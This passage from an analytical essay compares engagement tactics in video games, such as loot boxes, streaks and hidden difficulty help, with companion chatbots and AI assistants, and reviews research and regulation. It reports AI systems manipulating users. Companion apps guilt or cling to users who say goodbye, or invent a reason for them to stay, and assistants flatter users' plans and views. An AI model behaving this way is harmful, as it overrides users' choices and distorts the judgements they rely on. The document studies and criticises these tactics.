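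The gambling industry measured "time on device" and designed chairs, screens and payment systems to increase it by giving players fewer reasons to get up. On a slot machine with many paylines, a player can bet 20 credits, get 8 back and hear the sounds of a win, despite having lost 12. Schüll argues that addiction arises between the person and the machine, so its cause can't be found in the gambler alone. On her account, knowing the odds would not help much, because the player isn't there for the prize. Her interviews describe what heavy gamblers experience but cannot show how many players become heavy gamblers.

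The machine zone sounds a lot like flow, except that a slot machine offers no challenge for the player's skill to match.

Ian Bogost, a game designer and critic, attacked gamification, which means adding points, badges and levels to things that are not games. In *Gamification is Bullshit* (2011) and related essays, he argued that marketers had taken the least important parts of games and presented them as the source of games' power. Points keep track of play, but they don't make it worth doing. A company that rewards customers with badges gets real loyalty for something that costs it nothing. He proposed calling the practice "exploitationware".

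Bogost had already built a satire of *FarmVille* called *Cow Clicker* (2010). Players got a cow, which they could click once every six hours. They could pay to shorten the wait or invite friends to add cows to their pasture. Tens of thousands of people played, and some became devoted. This embarrassed Bogost, but it also complicates his criticism, because some players enjoyed the joke and each other's company even though the point system was empty.

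The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen makes a more general argument about scores in *Games: Agency as Art* (2020). He says players take on a simple goal, such as getting a ball through a hoop, until the game ends, and enjoy its clarity because ordinary life offers so little of it. Value capture happens when, outside a game, a person with rich, hard-to-state values is offered a simplified, usually numerical version of them and lets that version take over their decisions. For example, someone buys a step counter to become healthier and ends up walking around late at night to reach 10,000 steps, although sleep would do more for their health.

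Value capture differs from the other complaints because the person in this example has not been tricked and may be pleased with the result. Satisfaction surveys would not detect the problem, since the person now judges their life by the score.

It also makes value capture hard to demonstrate. A step counter gets some people to walk who otherwise wouldn't, and a simple target can serve a richer aim without replacing it. *The Hidden Cost of Personal Quantification*, a 2016 paper by the consumer researcher Jordan Etkin, gives Nguyen partial support. In its experiments, people who could see a count of an activity such as walking did more of it but enjoyed it less. This shows that a number can change how much people enjoy an activity, but not that it changes what they value.

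Nguyen's argument applies to companies too. A studio may start by wanting to make a good game and measure retention as a rough sign of success. After a few years of weekly reports, it may judge a game only by how well it retains players.

### Choice, persuasion and addiction

Defenders of these designs reply that people choose to play, usually for free, and can delete the game at any time. They have a strong point. Most players never buy a loot box. Many who play a farming game for ten minutes a day like having a small task to return to, and critics who call that pleasure false have to explain how they know.

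Players' choice is a weaker defence when the cost only becomes clear later. Players of the city game *SimCity Social*, for example, chose a game that felt generous on the first day, but energy runs short, and in the third week they have to pay to make it feel that way again. The defence is weaker still for children and for anyone who has tried to stop and failed.

Another reply is that persuasion is not always manipulation. A notification that a friend has replied to you is persuasive because it is true and you probably want to know. One useful test is whether the technique would still work if users understood it. A language learner may set up a streak because they know it will make them practise. A false "last chance" offer fails the test, since it works only on people who believe it. The test isn't perfect, because Schüll's gamblers often understood their machines well and kept playing.

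Critics also use the word "addictive" loosely. When the European Commission proposed rules on addictive design in November 2026, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, objected that social media addiction is not a recognized disorder and that the Commission had no clinical evidence that the design features cause addiction. ITIF (2026) argued that the Commission had confused addiction with engagement by defining such features through "excessive" use, and that this definition could equally cover books and television.

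A design can be unfair without making anyone ill. People can object to a game that withholds what a player has earned unless they log in by midnight, just as they can object to a pre-ticked box that adds insurance to an order. ITIF is right that a long session doesn't prove addiction, but these objections don't depend on addiction.

### Loot boxes and gambling problems

Loot boxes are the one technique here with a large body of research on possible harm. In 2018, David Zendle and Paul Cairns surveyed 7,422 players for *Video game loot boxes are linked to problem gambling*. People with more severe gambling problems spent more on loot boxes, and problem severity accounted for about 5% of the variation in spending (η² = 0.054).

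Later surveys have mostly found similar results. Two meta-analyses, by Garea and colleagues (2021) and Spicer and colleagues (2022), found correlations of 0.26 and 0.27 between loot box use and gambling problems. These are modest. With a correlation of 0.27, if both measures followed bell curves, a person in the top half for loot box use would have about a 59% chance of being in the top half for gambling symptoms, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Spicer and colleagues found a stronger correlation, 0.40, between loot box use and problematic video gaming.

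Such a correlation could arise in at least three ways. People may learn to gamble from loot boxes, people who already have gambling problems may be drawn to loot boxes, or a trait such as impulsiveness may lead to both. Researchers can't tell these apart with a survey taken at one moment.

Zendle conducted a small study of 112 players of *Heroes of the Storm*, a team game whose developer removed paid loot boxes. Problem gamblers had been spending more than other players. They spent less once the boxes were gone, while other players' spending did not fall in the same way. This suggests that the random element attracted money from problem gamblers in particular, although the study had no comparison group of players who kept their loot boxes. In a 2023 study, Gabriel Brooks and Luke Clark followed young adults for six months and found that non-gamblers who spent more on loot boxes were more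 likely to have started gambling by the end. The loot box spending came before the gambling but may not have caused it, since impulsive people may simply discover games before casinos.

There is some reason to protect people even if loot boxes don't cause gambling problems. If people who already have gambling problems buy more loot boxes, part of the income from loot boxes comes from people already in trouble. That would support spending limits and checks on heavy spenders better than it would support a general ban.

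### Affection levels and paid intimacy

Companion chatbots have borrowed several of these mechanics. Replika, one of the oldest companion apps, has awarded users experience points and levels for chatting and reserved romantic relationships for paying subscribers. Ani, an animated companion that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, had an affection score that rose as the user talked to the character, and higher scores unlocked more sexual behaviour.

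Dating games have had affection scores for decades, and players know that reaching a certain score unlocks a new scene. In a companion app, the score measures a relationship that the user may take more seriously. This fits Nguyen's description well, since closeness to another person is very hard to quantify and the app replaces it with a progress bar. The score also rewards the amount of conversation, which the company wants to increase, more reliably than it rewards anything a friend would care about.

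Charging for intimacy differs from charging for a sword in a game because users find it harder to leave as they grow more attached. When Replika removed erotic role-play in 2023, some users reacted with something like grief. A company whose users are that attached to a feature could charge them a great deal to keep it.

Vendors have been open about the commercial appeal of AI companions. *The case for adding AI companions to video games*, a sales post from Inworld, which makes software for AI characters, recommends companions as a way to get players to log in daily. Inworld has since labelled the post outdated. It suggests that companions could tailor rewards to each player or create an emotional connection that keeps people playing, as friends do in social games. A companion could also mention an expansion pack, or prompt a purchase by remarking that the player needs better armour. If a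 player seems to be losing interest, it could unlock a new feature. The post also suggests making players earn a companion's trust, perhaps starting with one who hates them and ending in romance.

Some of this is ordinary game design. Players have long earned the trust of fictional companions, and many of the best-loved characters in games started out hostile. The armour is different because a companion who says you need it sounds like an ally giving advice about the next fight, and the player can't tell whether the advice is meant to help them win or to sell armour. Inworld also cites its own survey of 1,000 players, in which 78% said they would spend more time on games with AI characters. This is weak evidence of what they would do, because Inworld sells the product and most respondents had never used it.

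### Messages that delay a goodbye

The best evidence on pressure from companion chatbots concerns what happens when a user tries to leave. People often say goodbye to a chatbot instead of just closing the app, so the software can detect that they are about to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports that users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, and in about 12% of conversations in each of two newer datasets. The rate was much higher in long conversations, sometimes above 50%.

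The researchers then tested six popular companion apps. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times per app. Two people classified each reply, looking for emotional manipulation.

| App | Farewells met with manipulation |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
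| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's overall figure of 37% is the average of the first five apps. Adding Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, would lower it to 31%. The most common tactic, in about a third of the manipulative replies, was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others implied that the chatbot would suffer, demanded an answer, hinted at something the user would miss, described physically holding the user back, or ignored the farewell.

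Most people leave without saying goodbye, so these messages probably affect a small share of conversations. If users say goodbye 12% to 23% of the time and the apps respond this way to 37% of goodbyes, the share is about 4% to 9%. It would be higher among the heaviest users.

To measure the effect, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults talk to a GPT-4 companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie responded with either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. Participants could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended in one of the same manipulative replies or a plainer neutral one, and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The table shows results from both experiments.

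| Reply to the farewell | Further messages | Time after the reply | Wish to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |

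All five replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The paper's headline claim that manipulation raised engagement by up to 14 times must refer to the number of messages, because time rose about sixfold and words about sevenfold, both from a very low base. The most effective reply kept people for an extra 82 seconds.

Enjoyment explained none of the increase in messages, words or time. Anger helped to explain the extra messages and words for all five replies, but not the extra time, probably because annoyed people sent a quick retort and left. Curiosity explained much of the effect of hinting at one more thing. In a sample of conversations that continued, 75% of people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% answered politely. One person offered to come back after eight that evening after the chatbot described grabbing them by the arm.

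Another experiment with 1,160 people found that the hint worked just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15, so it does not need an established relationship. The hint raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points on a 100-point scale but did not change average enjoyment.

The needy and controlling replies made people much more inclined to stop using the app and to warn others about it. The hint was by far the most effective at keeping people, but it did not significantly increase either reaction. A company that dropped only the tactics users complained about would therefore keep the one that worked best. Participants judged an imaginary app from two lines of text, so nobody knows whether real users would leave.

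The result for the hint also has a milder reading. If a friend says "before you go, one more thing", nearly everyone will ask what it is, and nobody would call the friend manipulative if there really was something to say. But Jessie had nothing in particular to say, so the hint was an invented reason to stay, and a count of messages doesn't distinguish an invented reason from a real one.

De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the apps use these tactics by design, but the audit can't establish this. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, many of them written by users, and a possessive character may cling because its author wanted melodrama. Chai, the only company on the list known to have trained a chatbot to prolong conversations, had the lowest rate of the five. Its 2023 experiments may not be a good guide to its current product, but if engagement training were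 the main cause, one would expect Chai to rank higher. Companion apps can also let people leave without these tactics, as Flourish does.

### Drifting into reliance

People can become dependent on a system even when nothing stops them from leaving. In Vecchione and colleagues' study of engagement-optimized care, most interviewees had started with emails, schoolwork or planning and moved on to personal troubles so gradually that they didn't notice. One participant realized it only when wondering why a conversation had been so upsetting.

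The researchers followed participants over six months, and eight of them kept diaries for four weeks. They link people's continued reliance to features such as constant availability, automatic validation and conversations with no natural end. They argue that companies should be held accountable for these features and the incentives behind them, whereas current safety work concentrates on what an assistant says in a crisis.

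Everyone in the study was already using an assistant for emotional support at least once a week, so it left out people who had tried this and given up. The features are also hard to separate from the benefits. A designer can remove withering crops from a farming game and lose only log-ins, because they do nothing for the player. Removing an assistant's constant availability would take away something several participants needed, which was an answer at 3 a.m., however often they raised the same subject.

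### Cases and laws in the United States

American regulators have mainly acted against games for deception and unauthorized charges. In December 2022 Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, agreed to pay $520 million to settle with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Of this, $275 million was a penalty for violating children's privacy and $245 million was for customer refunds. The FTC alleged that confusing buttons led players to buy things by accident, for instance while waking the game from sleep mode, and that children could run up charges without a parent's consent. Epic also locked the accounts of customers who disputed charges with their bank.

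The FTC's case against Cognosphere, the company behind *Genshin Impact*, dealt more directly with the design of loot boxes. In January 2025 Cognosphere agreed to pay $20 million to settle claims that it had collected children's data unlawfully and misled players about the odds and real cost of prizes. Players had to exchange money through several virtual currencies before opening a box, which made the price hard to work out. The settlement bars the company from selling loot boxes to anyone under 16 without a parent's consent, and requires it to publish the odds and let people buy the boxes directly with real money.

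Neither case treats it as unlawful to make a game hard to stop playing. A *Genshin* player over 16 who knows the odds and the price can still spend as much as before.

In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots, ordering Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to provide information. It asked how the companies make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. This type of inquiry gathers facts and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

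California went further with SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect on January 1, 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. If they know a user is a minor, they must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that it's time to take a break. People harmed can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

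An early version of the bill would have required operators to prevent companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use, but legislators removed this requirement. As a result, the law doesn't forbid a chatbot to plead with an adult who tries to leave, though it does require a reminder to take a break. It also exempts video game characters, provided they stick to the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health.

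### The European proposals

In autumn 2026, the European Commission proposed regulating the techniques themselves through the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, neither of which is law yet. According to *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026), these proposals are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

The KIDS Act, proposed on September 17, covers general conversational chatbots as well as AI companions that minors can use. It would require providers to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a provider could test for a harm that may take months to appear. Asking users would probably not be enough, since participants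 in Vecchione and colleagues' study did not notice their own drift.

The Digital Fairness Act followed on November 11. It would ban online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It also lists designs that are unfair in all circumstances, and the Commission could extend that list. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that existing EU rules of this kind apply only to online platforms, while the new ban would cover every trader with an online interface.

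For games, the proposal would do the following, according to Petrov (2026), in *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games*:

- Adults could still buy loot boxes, but games would have to show the odds and let players switch the boxes off.
- Games could not sell loot boxes, or purchases that help a player win or progress, to players under 18.
- Prices in virtual currency would have to appear in real money as well, without counting bulk discounts.
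- Adults could turn off features designed to encourage compulsive use, such as streaks and notifications they did not trigger.

The bans for minors apply if a game is directed at them or the company is reasonably certain that a player is under 18. Industry groups say this would include every game that PEGI, Europe's age-rating system, rates below 18. Since June 2026, PEGI has given games with paid random items a rating of at least 16. Petrov points out that, if the industry groups are right, games rated 16 could not sell those items, so a football game with card packs would need an 18 rating to keep them.

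Industry groups called the proposal "unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate", while the consumer organization BEUC welcomed it. Some digital-rights campaigners think it is too weak. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes the new bans but objects that the proposal leaves too much for users to do. An off switch helps people who know a feature is affecting them and look for the setting. The Commission estimates that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion a year in harm to consumers, including the value of lost time.

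EU consumer law forbids unfair practices that distort a consumer's "transactional decision". The proposal makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as such a decision, as *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) notes. A companion chatbot that invents a reason for the user to stay another minute could then break the law without selling anything, although a regulator would still have to show that the message was manipulative.

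The European Parliament and the member states can still change the proposed Digital Fairness Act. If they adopt it as it stands, it will apply 12 months after entering into force, and the Commission will be able to fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover in the largest cross-border cases.

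## Visible help, user settings and other limits on pleasing

The European proposals would require games to show loot box odds and let adults turn off streaks. Game designers have used gentler versions of both remedies for years. Some show players how the game is helping them, and many let players choose the difficulty. Developers of chat assistants now offer settings too, and have added their own written rules and tests.

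### Help that players can see

In his 2009 column for Game Developer, Johnson contrasts hidden rubber-banding with *Mario Kart*, a racing series that helps trailing drivers openly. Drivers collect items from mystery boxes, and those further behind tend to get better ones. The leader might get a shell to use against other cars near the front, while someone at the back might get a bullet that carries them to the middle of the pack.

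Both methods keep the race close. Johnson thinks players accept the open one because they understand the rule and know it will help them too if they fall behind. Drivers who win after riding a bullet also know they had help, which they wouldn't know if their rivals had secretly slowed down instead.

In *How Disclosing Skill Assistance Affects Play Experience in a Multiplayer First-Person Shooter Game* (2016), Depping and colleagues tested the usual assumption that help for weaker players has to be secret. Their game helped the weaker player aim, and telling players about this did not spoil the experience. Gordon, Kavanagh and colleagues reviewed ten experiments on helping weaker players in *Towards Handicapping for Online Competitive Video Games* (2026) and also concluded that disclosure did not reduce enjoyment. In several of those experiments, players who knew about the help felt more competent.

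In *How Can Assistance and Its Disclosure Promote Fairness in Inclusive Esports?*, Sako, Ikeda and colleagues (2025) had four players with upper limb disabilities compete in a shooter against five players without disabilities. Help with aiming cut the average gap in scores from 556 points to between 282 and 344. Telling players about the help made no notable difference to how they rated the matches, though with nine players only a large difference would have shown up. Seven of the nine thought games should disclose such help. The beginners without disabilities wanted to know because it would make losing easier to accept.

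Disclosing help can still hurt the people who receive it. *The Trick is to Stay Behind?* (Gonçalves, Barros and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier studies in which knowing about the help lowered weaker players' self-esteem, motivation or sense of achievement. In the paper's own experiment, eight pairs of players tried seven ways of evening up a contest. Players could enjoy help that made a comeback possible without guaranteeing a win, but disliked help that interfered with their controls.

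*Assistance in Games*, a student dissertation (Lusty, 2026), found that hidden help in a platform game improved players' experience and raised their opinion of their own skill. The higher opinion is a doubtful benefit, since the program supplied some of that skill.

The evidence suggests that designers can usually be open about help without making a game less enjoyable. It doesn't refute Dill's warning about *Warcraft*, because he was describing a game that always let the player win, whereas a player who gets help with aiming can still lose.

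### Players who believed in an AI that did not exist

Telling players about a feature can change their experience even if the feature doesn't exist. Denisova and Cairns (2015), in *The Placebo Effect in Digital Games*, used *Don't Starve*, in which the player gathers food and materials and avoids monsters on a randomly generated map. They had 21 students play two 20-minute sessions and falsely told them that an adaptive AI would match the world to their skill in one session. In a second experiment, 40 people played one session each, and only half were falsely told about the AI.

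| | Told that the AI adapted | Not told this |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion, first experiment | 119.9 | 111.9 |
| Immersion, second experiment | 124.2 | 116.0 |
| Enjoyment, second experiment (1–5) | 4.25 | 4.60 |

The immersion questionnaire measures how absorbed people feel, on a scale from 31 to 155. In both experiments, players felt more absorbed when they believed in the AI. In the first, they also rated the supposedly adaptive session as more enjoyable, but they knew they were comparing two versions and may have looked for a difference. The second experiment avoided this problem and did not show that believing in the AI increased enjoyment. The paper's text reports that the informed group enjoyed the game more, but its printed averages show that they enjoyed it less, and the difference was not statistically significant.

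Players attributed chance events to the AI. Some said it had put materials where they needed them, and others said it had moved materials away or sent more monsters. In the first experiment, 11 people found the "adaptive" session harder and 10 found it easier.

Denisova and Cairns then tested real adaptation in *Player Experience and Deceptive Expectations of Difficulty Adaptation in Digital Games* (2019). They divided 120 people into six groups to play a 90-second shooting game. Half had an ordinary timer, and half had one that ran slower for players who were doing badly and faster for those doing well. Within each half, a third of the players were told nothing about adaptation, a third were told that the timer adapted, and a third got a full explanation.

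The adaptive timer made the game more absorbing, and so did the full explanation, whether or not it was true. Denisova and Cairns had expected players to be less absorbed the more they knew about the adaptation, but found no sign of this. Players who were told only that the timer adapted scored higher than those who were told nothing, averaging 408 points against 336. Some informed players said they had tried to use the timer to their advantage, so disclosure can change how people play as well as how they feel.

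This was a short single-player game, so there were no other players to resent the help. Denisova and Cairns note that experienced *Mario Kart* players sometimes consider it unfair when other players get help.

### What a label on an assistant could do

The placebo experiments are a reason to be careful with labels on AI products. If a company describes its assistant as candid, users may find it more candid whether or not anything has changed. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect outside games. People solving word puzzles expected to do better when they believed an adaptive AI was supporting them, although they had no such support. So users' impressions can't show that a label is true. A company that wants to know whether a new version is less sycophantic should test that version's answers,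 and should not tell users which version they have before asking for their opinions.

Accurately labelling advice as AI-generated may not protect people either. In the *Science* experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people trusted advice less when they thought it came from an AI, but approval affected their judgement just as much. A specific warning that the assistant tends to take the user's side might work better, since Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that people can allow for a slant they expect.

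But even a perfect warning cannot replace the information that flattery removes. In the earlier example, someone who treats praised drafts as good and the others as bad will be right 80% of the time with the candid reader and 60% with the flattering assistant. Knowing the assistant's exact habits doesn't raise the 60%.

*Mario Kart*'s solution transfers poorly here. Praise loses most of its value once the writer knows that nearly every draft gets it, whereas a bullet moves the car just as far even when the driver knows why the game provided it.

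### Choosing a difficulty and choosing a tone

Johnson distinguishes difficulty levels from cheating, because a player who picks a hard level is asking for a greater challenge. He admits the distinction is blurry in practice. For example, players who look into the discounts *Civilization* gives the computer usually understand why it needs them.

The nearest equivalent in an assistant is a setting for its personality or tone. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT offered four optional personalities called Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd. OpenAI said all of them met its internal standard for limiting sycophancy. It later added more personalities and a separate control for warmth.

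Players who choose a difficulty setting know roughly what they will get. A tone setting is less clear, because users may think it changes only the style of the answers. The research on warm models showed that training a model to be warmer can also make it less accurate. A developer could check for this by asking the same factual questions under every setting and comparing the errors. The setting has changed the advice as well as the tone if the friendly version approves a business plan that the blunt version rejects.

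*Kindness or Sycophancy?* measured how an assistant's style affected decisions in bargaining and cooperative games. Moderate empathy improved decisions, but excessive empathy became unhelpful sycophancy. The best level depended on the user's emotional and mental state, so someone who picks one tone and keeps it will sometimes have the wrong one.

### The protest over GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu on August 7, 2025, the day it launched GPT-5. Users protested immediately. Many said the new model was cold, and some described losing a friend. Within days OpenAI gave paying subscribers access to GPT-4o again, and the following week it said it was making GPT-5 warmer.

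The protest is good evidence that some users badly wanted the warmer system, but not that most did. Satisfied users had no reason to join in, and some of the complaints were about losing a familiar tool without notice. The protesters also weren't asking for the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn more than three months earlier. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand because only paying users could choose the model. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users is hundreds of thousands of people.

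*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* describes what people liked and disliked in more detail, using 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the ChatGPT forum on Reddit from July to December 2025. Some users said that validation had helped them recognize abuse, criticize themselves less or get through a mental health crisis. A mental health practitioner defended GPT-4o for telling people in despair that they had shown courage by seeking support.

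Other users described being misled. One had been sure a project would succeed, then learned that the assistant's enthusiasm was flattery and gave up, saying "I can't tell what's real anymore." Another, who had health anxiety, complained that the assistant supplied illness statistics on request and then offered more.

The researchers estimate that about 10% of the discussion was positive about sycophancy and similar behaviour, and about 9% was negative. These figures come from word lists and are very rough. The 73 search terms included "letter", "press" and "political", so the collection probably contains many unrelated posts.

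### Can a user sensibly choose to be flattered?

Players who choose an easy level know it is easy and can still enjoy it, because they wanted the story or a relaxing evening. A user can reasonably choose comfort from an assistant in the same way, and forbidding this would also be patronizing. For example, someone who has just been through a divorce may want an hour of kindness and have no decision to make that night.

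Choosing to be praised makes less sense when the user needs the answer to make a decision. A person who sets an assistant to praise every business plan, and then relies on that praise when borrowing money, has given up the information they needed. They also have to forget the setting to enjoy the praise, which a player on an easy level doesn't have to do. If the conversation is about a quarrel, the other person in the quarrel never agreed to the setting.

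One Reddit user compared ChatGPT's approach to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers' idea of "unconditional positive regard". The comparison is a better argument for warmth than for agreement, because a therapist can accept a client completely and still doubt that the client should quit their job.

It is sensible for users to choose a warm manner, and sometimes to ask only for encouragement, but not to choose inflated judgements as a permanent setting. A developer could support the first two choices without offering inflated judgements by letting settings change the assistant's phrasing but not its judgements. Omissions are harder to handle, because an assistant that leaves out a plan's main weakness to keep the mood pleasant has changed its judgement without saying anything false.

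### Rules and tests at OpenAI and Anthropic

After its 2025 rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even if A/B tests looked good. It also planned a trial in which volunteers could give feedback before a release.

When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI reported that sycophantic replies to requests written to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6%. It also reported that sycophancy in ordinary conversations had fallen by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. Many GPT-4o users rejected GPT-5 as cold. Their protest doesn't prove that they missed the flattery, because GPT-5 differed in other ways too, but it shows the commercial risk of removing it.

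Also in August 2025, OpenAI published its aims for ChatGPT, which included helping people use their attention well rather than holding it. ChatGPT began to show a message in long sessions asking whether it was a good time for a break. Users can dismiss this reminder and carry on, and it doesn't change what they gain by continuing. Booth's director in *Left 4 Dead* did change that for players, by removing most of the threats for a while, and so did Blizzard, by rewarding players for resting. The Reddit study suggests letting users see how long they spend with an assistant and set their own limits, but it acknowledges that research on such tools has had mixed results.

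In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance to the standard safety tests for its models. In difficult conversations of this kind, an updated GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI chose the conversations, defined good behaviour and graded the replies automatically, so the figures are better evidence of improvement on its own test than of how users fare.

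In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic says it wants Claude to avoid flattery, and to avoid encouraging people to use or depend on it when this is not in their real interest. Anthropic considers reliance acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn to write it can reasonably depend on Claude for that. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while also helping the person find support elsewhere. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude as they would to a good friend, because it does them good and not out of compulsion.

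This standard is better than a count of return visits, which would treat both kinds of return alike. But it is much harder to measure, because someone has to find out what users would endorse on reflection. A written principle also does not guarantee the behaviour, as *From Constitutions to Control* found with its reward model.

Anthropic's own sycophancy tests gave very different results depending on the method. In December 2025, it reported that its Claude 4.5 models scored 70% to 85% lower for sycophancy than Claude Opus 4.1 in simulated conversations. It also had the new models continue real conversations in which older models had behaved badly. This test is harder because a model tends to continue in the manner of the preceding text, so one that rarely starts flattering users may still continue flattery that is already under way. Claude Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately only 10%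 of the time, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so 37% of the time.

The companies have probably reduced the most blatant flattery, but the more recent models tested by Conlon and Schwardmann and by Naveed and Fain were still biased towards the user.

### How users detect and counter flattery

Many users test assistants for flattery themselves instead of waiting for the companies to act. In the Reddit study, some tested ChatGPT by proposing ideas they knew to be bad. Others pretended to be a different person, asked the same question in several ways, or compared its answers with those of another assistant. These tests are informal versions of researchers' methods. For example, pretending to be the other person in a quarrel resembles Naveed and Fain's test of whether an assistant tells both sides they weren't at fault.

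Memory is a less reliable method. One user recalled the April release of GPT-4o as objective and the versions after May as too agreeable. That is roughly the opposite of OpenAI's account, unless the user meant a version from before the late-April update.

By a rough count, about 8% of the discussion concerned instructions for reducing sycophancy. Users told the assistant to challenge faulty reasoning, asked what they were overlooking, or kept their own opinion out of the question. For example, one user suggested asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of saying that a banana had made them ill and asking about allergies. Anthropic's similar advice includes using neutral language, starting a new conversation and talking to someone you trust.

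Experiments support some of this. Hiding an opinion should help, since revealing it changed the feedback in Sharma and colleagues' tests. But a question that hides the opinion can also leave out useful information, as the banana question leaves out the symptoms that a good medical answer would need. Instructions can help too, since Naveed and Fain's objective version was better than the ordinary one at keeping correct answers because of its instructions alone. But an assistant told to find weaknesses will find some in any plan, so the user still has to judge which ones matter.

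Some users skip the compliments. This saves time, but they still see the one-sided selection of facts. In Rathje and colleagues' experiment, that selection did more than validation to make opinions extreme.

Another user recommended checking at least three independent sources, but chatbots may not be independent of one another. If three flattering assistants like the one in the example judged drafts independently, a draft that all three praised would have a 67% chance of being good, compared with 56% for one that a single assistant praised. If they all tended to praise the same drafts, the second and third opinions would add little or nothing.

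All of these methods require the user to already suspect flattery. The people in this study had come to a forum to discuss ChatGPT, and many were already annoyed with it. But Rathje and colleagues' participants thought the chatbot that validated them was unbiased, and people who think that have no reason to change a setting or ask for a second opinion.

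## Where the comparison with games fails

Games and assistants differ in several ways, and each difference weakens a particular lesson from game design. For example, video game players know that somebody built the game to entertain them, but Rathje and colleagues' participants had no such reason to be wary of a chatbot that agreed with them about gun control.

### Consent to an illusion

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". In his longer definition, quoted in The Marginalian's *The Grasshopper, the Game of Life, and the "Lusory Attitude"* (2026), players pursue a goal using only the means that the rules permit, the rules forbid more efficient means, and players accept the rules because they make the activity possible. In golf, for example, the goal is to get a ball into a hole. Carrying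 it there would be easiest, but anyone who does that isn't playing golf. Suits called this acceptance of the rules the lusory attitude, from the Latin word for play.

He contrasted games with technical activity, in which people look for the most efficient way to reach a goal. Someone who asks an assistant how to contest a parking fine is engaged in technical activity, because they want the fine cancelled with as little trouble as possible. The lesson of *Left 4 Dead*, that people can enjoy a struggle they didn't ask for, therefore mostly doesn't apply. An assistant that objects just to make the conversation livelier is creating an obstacle the user never agreed to. If the appeal is likely to fail, the obstacle already exists and the assistant should point it out. Students are a partial exception, because working through a problem may be the most efficient way to learn.

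The Dutch historian Johan Huizinga put more emphasis on the separation between play and the rest of life. In *Homo Ludens* (1938), he described play as a free activity that people consciously place outside "ordinary" life as "not serious", although it can absorb them completely. Play has its own time, place and rules, as a tennis match does. Later writers on games used his phrase "magic circle" for the space in which the rules of play replace the usual ones.

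Dill similarly assumes that video game players are "willing participants" who want to believe in the illusion and will forgive a lot to keep it going. Their consent is only general, however. A *Warcraft* player agreed to pretend that an army was attacking, but probably never considered whether the attackers would always stop in time.

Someone who asks an assistant whether their landlord can keep the deposit hasn't given even this general consent. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, some participants thought they were getting an outside opinion and said the approving AI had given them "helpful guidance free from bias". Players' consent partly excuses *Warcraft*'s attack waves and Meier's altered odds, but the developer of an assistant that gives advice doesn't have that excuse.

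### How much use is advice, work or role-play

Consent would matter less if people used assistants mainly for fun. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 2,002 adults. The table shows what respondents who used chatbots at least weekly did with them.

| Activity | Do this at least occasionally |
|---|---|
| Practical tasks, such as writing or looking up facts | 91% |
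| Planning and brainstorming | 75% |
| Personal and emotional support | 31% |
| Deep conversation | 25% |
| Role-play and talking to characters | 14% |

Of all respondents, 67% trusted chatbots at least somewhat on health and 69% on legal matters, compared with 38% on personal relationships. The survey used an online panel, which probably overstates how common chatbot use is. In the sample, 93% had tried a chatbot, compared with 58% in a 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC.

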